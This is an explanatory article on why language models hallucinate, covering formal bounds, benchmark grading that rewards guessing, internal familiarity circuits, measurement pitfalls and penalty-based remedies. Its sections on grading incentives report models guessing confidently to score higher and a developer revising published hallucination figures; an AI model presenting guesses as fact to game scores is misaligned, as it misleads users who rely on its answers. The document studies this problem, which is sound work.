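# Verification, betting and adversarial checking as remedies for hallucination in language models

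## What hallucination is and why language models do it

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. The text is nearly always fluent and much of it is true, but some of it is false, such as a description of a court ruling that no court gave or a scholarly article that nobody wrote. Researchers call this hallucination, which here means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Some prefer "confabulation", because the model has no disorder of perception. OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* uses much the same definition and describes the problem as a fundamental challenge for every large language model.

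People who need truthful output from language models have tried checking claims against documents, having models stake points or play money on their answers, and having models look for flaws in one another's reasoning. False statements have several causes, and whether a remedy can work depends on the cause.

A language model makes a factual error when its statement is false, and a faithfulness error when its statement departs from the document it was supposed to work from. If a company's annual report lists 40 employees when the true number is 45, a summary that gives 40 is faithful but factually wrong, one that gives 45 is factually right but unfaithful, and one that gives 400 is both wrong and unfaithful. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) takes both notions from earlier surveys. An older vocabulary, which *Hallucination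 is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) describes as conventional, separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the input, from "extrinsic" ones, which cannot be verified from the input.

The best-known examples come from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles and years, and both named the wrong university.

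In each of these cases the model could have abstained (declined to answer), for instance by saying "I don't know". The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions asked, so a model can lower it by knowing more or by answering fewer questions.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to give high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous corpus. The resulting base model imitates text well. In post-training, they use human ratings, example conversations and automatically graded tasks to turn the base model into an assistant. One aim of this stage is to reduce the number of false statements the assistant makes.

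An obvious explanation for hallucination is that the corpus contains falsehoods and the model repeats them. It does, but this cannot be the whole story. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* as the successor to the 2025 preprint, assume a corpus with no errors at all and prove that pretraining still pushes a model towards making them. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.)

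Their proof connects writing true text with the simpler task of recognising it. They split the set of all plausible texts into V, the valid ones, and E, the erroneous ones. "I don't know" counts as valid. They then define the "Is-It-Valid" problem, in which the task is to label each text as valid or not. Half of the texts come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.

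Any language model can sit this examination, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to pass a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts, and to reject it otherwise. The theorem then reads:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of examination items that the model, used as a classifier in this way, labels wrongly.
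- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is usually small, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives more than 1/|E|. Then δ is the gap between the total probability the model puts on T and the total that the true source of the data puts on T.

In the proof, each erroneous text that the classifier wrongly passes has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the examination, but the model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Such texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

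Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. The true source assigns probability only to valid texts, and its total below the threshold is exactly twice the probability that the classifier makes a mistake there. A calibrated model assigns the same total to this region, to within δ. Valid texts can receive very little of the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the contributions from the regions above and below the threshold gives the bound, which is the sense in which generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

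A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the corpus and the model must name a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which is correct for the false ones but wrong for the true one, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since no text lies above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

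Everything now hangs on δ. Calibration in general means agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements are true: it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The theorem needs much less than this, only that two totals match at one threshold. And pretraining tends to make them match. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes of a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, set out the reason. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by 1 + α and rescale so that everything again sums to one. Apart from a constant, the pretraining loss becomes

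log(1 + α·p̂(T)) − p(T)·log(1 + α),

where p̂(T) is the model's total for T and p(T) the true total. At α = 0 the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment improves the fit, and training has not yet reached a minimum. This assumes a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is reasonable for large networks. It also agrees with OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which the 2025 preprint reproduces: the base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

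The formula also holds for models that never err. A model that always outputs "I don't know" has an error rate of zero. It does badly as an Is-It-Valid classifier, because it rejects every valid text except that one, but its miscalibration, δ, is exactly as large, so the terms cancel. A model that only recites its training examples also makes no errors if the corpus is clean. Its δ equals the probability of all the true texts it has not seen, which brings the bound to zero or below. Both models avoid errors by imitating the source of their training data poorly, which is the one thing pretraining penalises.

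### Facts that appear once

The general bound does not show how often a model will fail on real questions, so Kalai and colleagues turn to what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer and no pattern connects the answers. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help a model work out the next person's.

Call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then satisfies

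err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The numerator there is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

The share of facts seen only once in training predicts errors on facts never seen, through an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample have appeared only once, then roughly a fifth of future draws will be items that have not appeared at all. The model has no information about those items. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes this precise by treating each unseen answer as if it were picked at random after training had finished. Whatever the classifier has settled on, it will then be wrong half the time on average.

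Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is true only for very large samples. The figures below come from putting sr = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0 into the formula. The last column uses a companion result, which gives an upper bound on the hallucination rate of a particular calibrated learner that memorises what it has seen and spreads its guesses evenly over the rest.

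| Training examples | Finite-sample term | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Ceiling for the memorising learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | none | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With a hundred million examples, the lower and upper bounds nearly meet and the rule of thumb works well, but with a million it overstates the guarantee by more than half.

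The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. Suppose a corpus contains a hundred birthdays, of which twenty appear once and eighty appear ten times each. A fifth of the facts are singletons, but the corpus has 820 examples, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. The illustration with "20% of birthday facts" leaves out this distinction.

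The bound fits some of what models do. Base models rarely get national capitals wrong, and capitals appear many times in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns, which they describe as largely confirming the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration. But they point out that the bound does not explain invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Titles of books and articles recur on web pages, in CVs and in bibliographies, so few references should be singletons. This does not refute the bound, which sets only a minimum rate of hallucination, but it does mean that some other cause must be at work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

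### Why post-training leaves them in place

The theorem also holds for a finished assistant, but it does not necessarily imply that an assistant that has learned to abstain will make errors, because abstaining can make δ large enough to push the lower bound on errors to zero or below. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), a co-author of the paper, says that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination, though it has not yet done so.

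Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are marked encourages language models to guess. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. The formal result holds for any beliefs the model might have, provided some answer would earn the mark, because at least one answer then has a positive chance of scoring and abstaining has none. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini (20.6% to 16.0%), although it answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8% wrongly.

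To find out how common such marking is, the authors checked ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards as they stood in 2025. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They range from multiple-choice science questions to software repairs that must pass tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of one to ten. Its grading instructions assign three or four to a reply that does not help the user, and five or six to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest abstention may well score lower than a partly invented answer.

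Ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards are not a random sample, and Kalai and colleagues point out that HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains tests in which "I don't know" is the correct answer. Still, their finding about how the field grades models is hard to dispute. It is less certain that this grading shapes how models behave. The link depends on developers choosing data, methods and finished models with these scores in mind, which is plausible and which Kalai and colleagues assert happens in practice, but their survey does not measure it. Developers also work against this incentive. Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, for example, mentions training examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. Since post-training has reduced hallucination a good deal, the grading argument is best read as an explanation of why progress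 has been slower than it could have been. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can set its threshold for answering accordingly.

### What happens inside the network

The grading argument treats the model as a black box that guesses when it is unsure. Researchers who studied the internals of language models have found a slightly different mechanism, which detects whether a name is familiar.

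Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate components, to look for components that were active on one group and inactive on the other. They found such components for both groups, most clearly in the middle layers, and the same ones worked across all four types of entity. For example, one component is active on "LeBron James" and another on the made-up player "Wilson Brown".

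These components affect whether the model answers, as well as correlating with what it knows. When the researchers raised the "unknown" component in the smallest model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in a separate demonstration it declined to answer about a famous basketball player. When they removed that component's direction from the network's weights, refusals fell sharply. Raising the "known" component had a weaker effect on average, but it could make the model invent facts about someone it had previously declined to answer about, as it did with Wilson Brown. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the components in the base model, yet they also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training uses a signal that pretraining has already created.

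In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude models decline to answer by default, which surprised its researchers. According to its paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know, and they can cause hallucinations when they misfire. A reader's review of the paper gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

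This account complicates the explanation based on incentives. If a model guesses because guessing raises its score, changing the scoring should change its behaviour. If it answers because a familiar name has suppressed its refusal, it may have no internal signal of uncertainty when one would be useful, and penalising errors will help only as far as training can sharpen that signal. The two accounts are compatible, and both probably hold for some errors. The evidence from inside networks is narrower, however, because it comes from a few models and mostly from simple questions about named things. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this kind of self-knowledge may not extend beyond recalling facts.

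### Other causes

Several sources of error have nothing to do with rare facts or with marking. The 2025 preprint goes through them.

False training data is the plainest. Corpora contain misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and base models reproduce them. Post-training removes some of the common ones.

A model can also hallucinate because it is poorly suited to the task. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. The right answer is one. Models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have no direct access to the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly, which suggests that the error came from the model rather than the data. A trigram model, an older type, predicts each word from only the two before it. It must therefore make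 the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Its error rate over these two prompts is provably at least one half, however much text it is trained on.

Models can also get unfamiliar questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training data and which some models may get wrong. Other questions are beyond any practical computation. If a model is asked to decrypt a well-encrypted message, for example, "I don't know" is the only reliable reply.

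### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Headlines have often said that language models will always hallucinate. The claim has a proof behind it, so it matters exactly what the proof covers.

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and ground truth as another function that gives the one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with ground truth on at least one question. They list all possible models, at all stages of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and number all questions the same way. They then define a ground truth whose answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely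 many questions. A model therefore can't eliminate all its hallucinations by checking its own work. The same is true of a group of models, because the group counts as one larger model in the proof.

The proof's weakness is that it constructs the ground truth specifically to defeat the models on the list, and nothing shows that the questions people ask resemble it. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their definition, read strictly, would count "I don't know" as a disagreement with the truth. They also concede that the theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside information about the answers, for instance from a search engine or a database. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, gives its own proofs that hallucination is inevitable and likewise describes retrieval as a way around this limit.

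Suzuki and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, there are infinitely many sentences of a million words or more, and no user will ever type one. They prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, the probability of hallucinating can be made as close to zero as one likes, even though the model still fails on an infinite set of inputs. They conclude that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a law of computation. However, they don't show that any real corpus is good enough.

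Kalai and colleagues use a simpler example to argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A system that combines a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues could reply that their claim covers only "useful" models, which must sooner or later answer something outside their training data. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a system must attempt to count as a language model.

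Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, at least in the simpler setting of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The bound on base models does not settle this, because it allows a low error rate when the model is badly calibrated (a large δ). Das and Srivastava define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, even if it is badly calibrated, because facts are rare among unseen statements and the model cannot tell which ones they are. A larger corpus alone does not solve the problem.

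The setting is restrictive, however. It has no prompts, and it counts a statement as true only if the source of the documents could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out cases such as a model correctly adding two numbers that nobody has added in print. The narrower point that applies in practice is that a model needs a way to tell true statements from false ones when it goes beyond what it has read, or else it needs to abstain.

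### Which remedies reach which causes

When a model lacks a fact, such as a person's birthday, the direct remedy is to supply it through retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. Retrieval doesn't help with counting letters, and when the search finds nothing, binary marking still rewards a guess. Comparing the answer with the source document is also the natural way to check for faithfulness errors.

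Penalties for wrong answers, rewards for honest probabilities and training on a checker's verdicts all discourage guessing by making it worthwhile to abstain or express doubt. They don't add knowledge, and they depend on the model having a usable signal of its own uncertainty. The work on familiar and unfamiliar names suggests that such a signal exists but sometimes fails.

When a model is missing a fact, the answers it invents vary, so asking the same question several times can reveal the gap. Three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts are good evidence that the model does not know the date. But if the model has absorbed a misconception from thousands of web pages, it will give the same wrong answer each time, and the repetition will look like confirmation. Debate and prediction markets among models have a similar problem, because models that learned from much the same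 text are likely to share its mistakes. These methods help most when at least one participant has information the others lack, or can demonstrate an error by argument.

A calculator or a program can settle questions in arithmetic, code and other areas that have an exact test, without relying on a model's judgment. Longer reasoning also helps with these questions, as it did with the letters of "DEEPSEEK". When no test exists and no document records the answer, abstaining is the only protection against hallucination.

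## Measuring how often a model is wrong

Testing a remedy for hallucination requires counting errors with and without it. When a short question has one right answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong or abstain. A longer text contains many claims, so the checker (the person, program or model that judges them) has to separate them and count how many are supported and how many aren't. Testers can get very different percentages from the same counts because they divide by different totals.

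### The choice of denominator

OpenAI's SimpleQA test shows how much the choice matters. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the test, which has 4,326 questions on subjects from history to television. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, got fewer than half of them right. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models. The figures differ by up to six points from those in the *Nature* paper but show the same pattern. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

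| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Out of a hundred questions, o4-mini answers two more correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75k and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k. These scores are equal when k = 2/49, or about 0.04, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

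A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know what share of the answers a model gives are wrong. The last row shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. Some testers call this the "hallucination rate", which is easily confused with the error rate. A model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

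### How the tests work

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, uses this last definition. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, tries them on models from many laboratories to check that they are hard enough, and repairs or removes ambiguous ones. For example, it discarded a question about when the Python documentation last changed, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

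The model under test has no tools. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, then marks the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that admits to not knowing as not attempted. The net score is

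100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so partial answers and abstentions earn nothing, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of the real models came close to doing this: the most reticent attempted 42% of the questions.

Other tests of recall differ mainly in where the questions come from. SimpleQA's answer key contained mistakes, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides a cleaned set of 1,000 of its questions, with better instructions for the grader. The Parametric test in the FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts with questions that interest many users and keeps those that are hard for models. Wikipedia must support every answer, so the fact was probably in a model's training data. The answer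 must also not change over time, so a question about the US president has to name a year.

### Scores in late 2026

On the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, is therefore roughly 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy and has a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. When the two most accurate models don't have the right answer, they therefore guess wrongly more often than they abstain, despite instructions to abstain.

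Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and therefore answers fewer than 5% of all questions wrongly. However, its net score is outside the top three, so its accuracy can't be above about 66%. Whether it is a better source of facts than Fable 5.2 depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. A low hallucination rate alone is no evidence that a model knows much, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and on the previous version of the test Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

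In November 2025 only three models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with 36% accuracy, which implies it got about 31% of all questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of 49%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. A year later, Fable 5.2's share of wrong answers was less than half that of Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was slightly higher, so the improvement came from answering more questions correctly and not from abstaining more readily. The new version of the test has different questions, but it dropped ones that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores and makes the gain more impressive.

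Not every release follows this pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It also found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% versus 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% versus 63.6%). Both Fable models had net scores of about 43 because the newer model's extra right answers and extra wrong answers cancelled out.

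### Claims in long answers

Short questions are easy to grade, but the paper that introduced SimpleQA leaves open whether a model that answers them truthfully is also truthful in longer answers. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, in which an early mistake can affect later replies. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference fails a check or if the source does not support its content. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the test appeared, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it.

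The error rate for long answers depends on whether we count false claims or answers that contain at least one. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the rest. The error rate per claim is 2%, but 55% of such reports contain at least one false claim. A writer who will check every claim may care about the rate per claim, while a lawyer about to file the report may care about the rate per report. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test from the company Harvey gives a piece of work no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

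Counting false claims also misses what an answer leaves out. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, one of Artificial Analysis' coding tests, because it was more likely to omit key facts. A model can lower its rate of unsupported claims by writing less or by adding safe claims as padding, so a test of long answers needs a list of what a good answer should contain.

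### How the figures go wrong

A language model usually grades the answers, and it may accept some wrong ones. This helps models that guess more, because they give the grader more wrong answers to accept. If a grader passed one wrong answer in ten, o4-mini's accuracy in the SimpleQA comparison would rise by 7.5 points and gpt-5-thinking-mini's by only 2.6, widening o4-mini's lead from two points to almost seven. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed with those of human graders better than the grades of GPT-5 and two open models did. Overall agreement is only a partial safeguard, though, since a grader can agree with humans on nearly all right answers and abstentions and still be lenient with wrong answers.

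Test-makers tend to keep the questions that models get "wrong", which raises the share of questions with faulty answer keys. Suppose the key is wrong for 2 out of 100 candidate questions, and models answer 80% of the other 98 correctly. Removing the questions that models got right leaves about 20 sound questions and both faulty ones, so the share with faulty keys rises from 2% to 9%. If the best model's measured error rate is 12%, faulty keys on a few percent of the questions could account for a large part of it. Because the questions were selected to be hard, the error rate on the test is also not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

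A model may have seen the test questions in training, and memorised answers would raise its score. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and in October 2026 it compared 86 models' scores on the two sets. Net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991. This is good evidence against widespread training on the public questions, although individual models could still be exceptions.

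Another difficulty is that one model's score may include another model's answers. Anthropic's safeguards can pass a flagged request from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, and its scores include the older model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. A simple count of abstentions does not distinguish safety refusals from admissions of ignorance.

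The recall tests described above deliberately leave web search off, so their results are weak evidence of how often a product that looks things up is wrong. HalluHard's results with and without search give some idea of the difference, but only for one model and one kind of task. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters when search is available, since a model must understand the terms and acronyms in a question to search for them well. Their argument is a reason to test models both with and without search.

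Developers' own figures need the same scrutiny. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, which raised the claimed improvement from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 51% and 92% for the same two models. These results are too far apart to be measurements of the same thing, and a hallucination rate means little unless the test and the denominator are reported with it.

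Finally, the sample may be too small to detect the difference. If OpenAI used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between its two models is about 0.9 points, treating the two sets of results as independent. o4-mini's two-point lead is then just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 7,000 questions for each model, but a hundred would be enough to show the 49-point gap in error rates. Running the same questions again doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how much a model's replies vary, not how much the results depend on the choice of questions.

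### What a fair test of a remedy holds fixed

A fair test of a remedy compares the same version of the model with and without it, using the same settings, questions, answer key, grader and access to search. The model also needs the same permission to abstain in both conditions. If only the remedy's prompt says that "I don't know" is acceptable, that instruction may account for the whole improvement. The experimenter should use a separate set of questions to tune any settings of the remedy, such as how confident the model must be before it answers.

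Many remedies use a lot of model calls, so they should be compared with a plain model given the same number. Suppose three copies of a model answer a question and then revise their answers twice, which takes nine calls. Comparing the result with a single answer doesn't show that the discussion helped. The plain model should also get nine attempts, with its most common answer as the final one. Even with equal numbers of calls, the amount of computation can differ. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 earned the same score on Artificial Analysis' general index, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens (chunks of text) per task and Fable used 78,000.

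Comparisons of error rates must also hold the share of questions answered equal, or report results at several levels of it. Otherwise any method that makes a model abstain more will look like a success. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 48% of the questions, getting 26% of the total wrong and 22% right. If o4-mini abstained at random until it answered the same share, its error rate would fall from 75% to 36% without any improvement in its judgment, and its accuracy would fall from 24% to 12%. Random abstention can't explain the remaining ten-point difference in errors between the two models.

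Comparing a model's answers with and without a remedy, question by question, also makes a real gain easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 questions a remedy corrects 60 wrong answers and spoils 20 right ones, raising accuracy from 50% to 54%. Counting these changes gives the 4-point gain a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the gain is clear. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would give a margin of about 4.4 points, and the same gain could be chance. The count also includes the 20 spoiled answers, which the overall accuracy figures don't show.

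## Asking a model to stake points on its answer

A tester can remove the incentive to guess by turning each answer into a bet. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence target. The model should answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below.

### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. On average, answering earns

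p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points. Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure of its answer stands to gain 0.6 points on average when a mistake costs 1, and 0.2 points when it costs 3. When a mistake costs 9 it stands to lose a full point, so it should abstain.

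Some human exams also penalize wrong answers. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A penalty of L points corresponds to a confidence target of L/(1 + L), which here is 0.2, the chance of picking the right option at random.

Under this rule, a model's total score is above zero only if more than a fraction t of the answers it gives are right. A model with a negative total would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

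A tester who wants to avoid negative marks can create the same incentive by giving one point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiment because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

### Stating the penalty in the question

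No single target suits every use. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If testers don't disclose the penalty for mistakes, a low one will favour models that guess often and a high one will favour models that often abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" tests, in which each question states how the grader will score mistakes and abstentions. One model can then do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. They also want the established benchmarks to adopt such rubrics, since developers pay less attention to special tests of hallucination.

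A February 2026 experiment tested this on all of SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. It compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The net scores in the table subtract a point for each wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
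|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no rubric stated | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| The same, with the remedy | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Net score, no rubric stated | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| The same, with the remedy | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Net score, rubric stated | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| The same, with the remedy | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The error rate is the accuracy minus the net score. Without a stated rubric, the remedy cut GPT-5's error rate from 44% to 14% and Gemini's from 28% to 9%. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

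Stating the penalty raised the net score by 3 points for Gemini and 20 for Grok, even when the model did not answer twice and compare. Answering twice and comparing helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than the stated penalty did, but it takes three model calls, while an ordinary answer takes one.

When the rubric set no penalty for mistakes, the remedy raised every model's accuracy by one or two points. But the researchers had changed the remedy for this case because abstaining makes no sense without a penalty. The model instead chose the better of its two answers. This result shows that a system can adapt its behaviour to the stated stakes, but not that the original remedy is harmless to accuracy.

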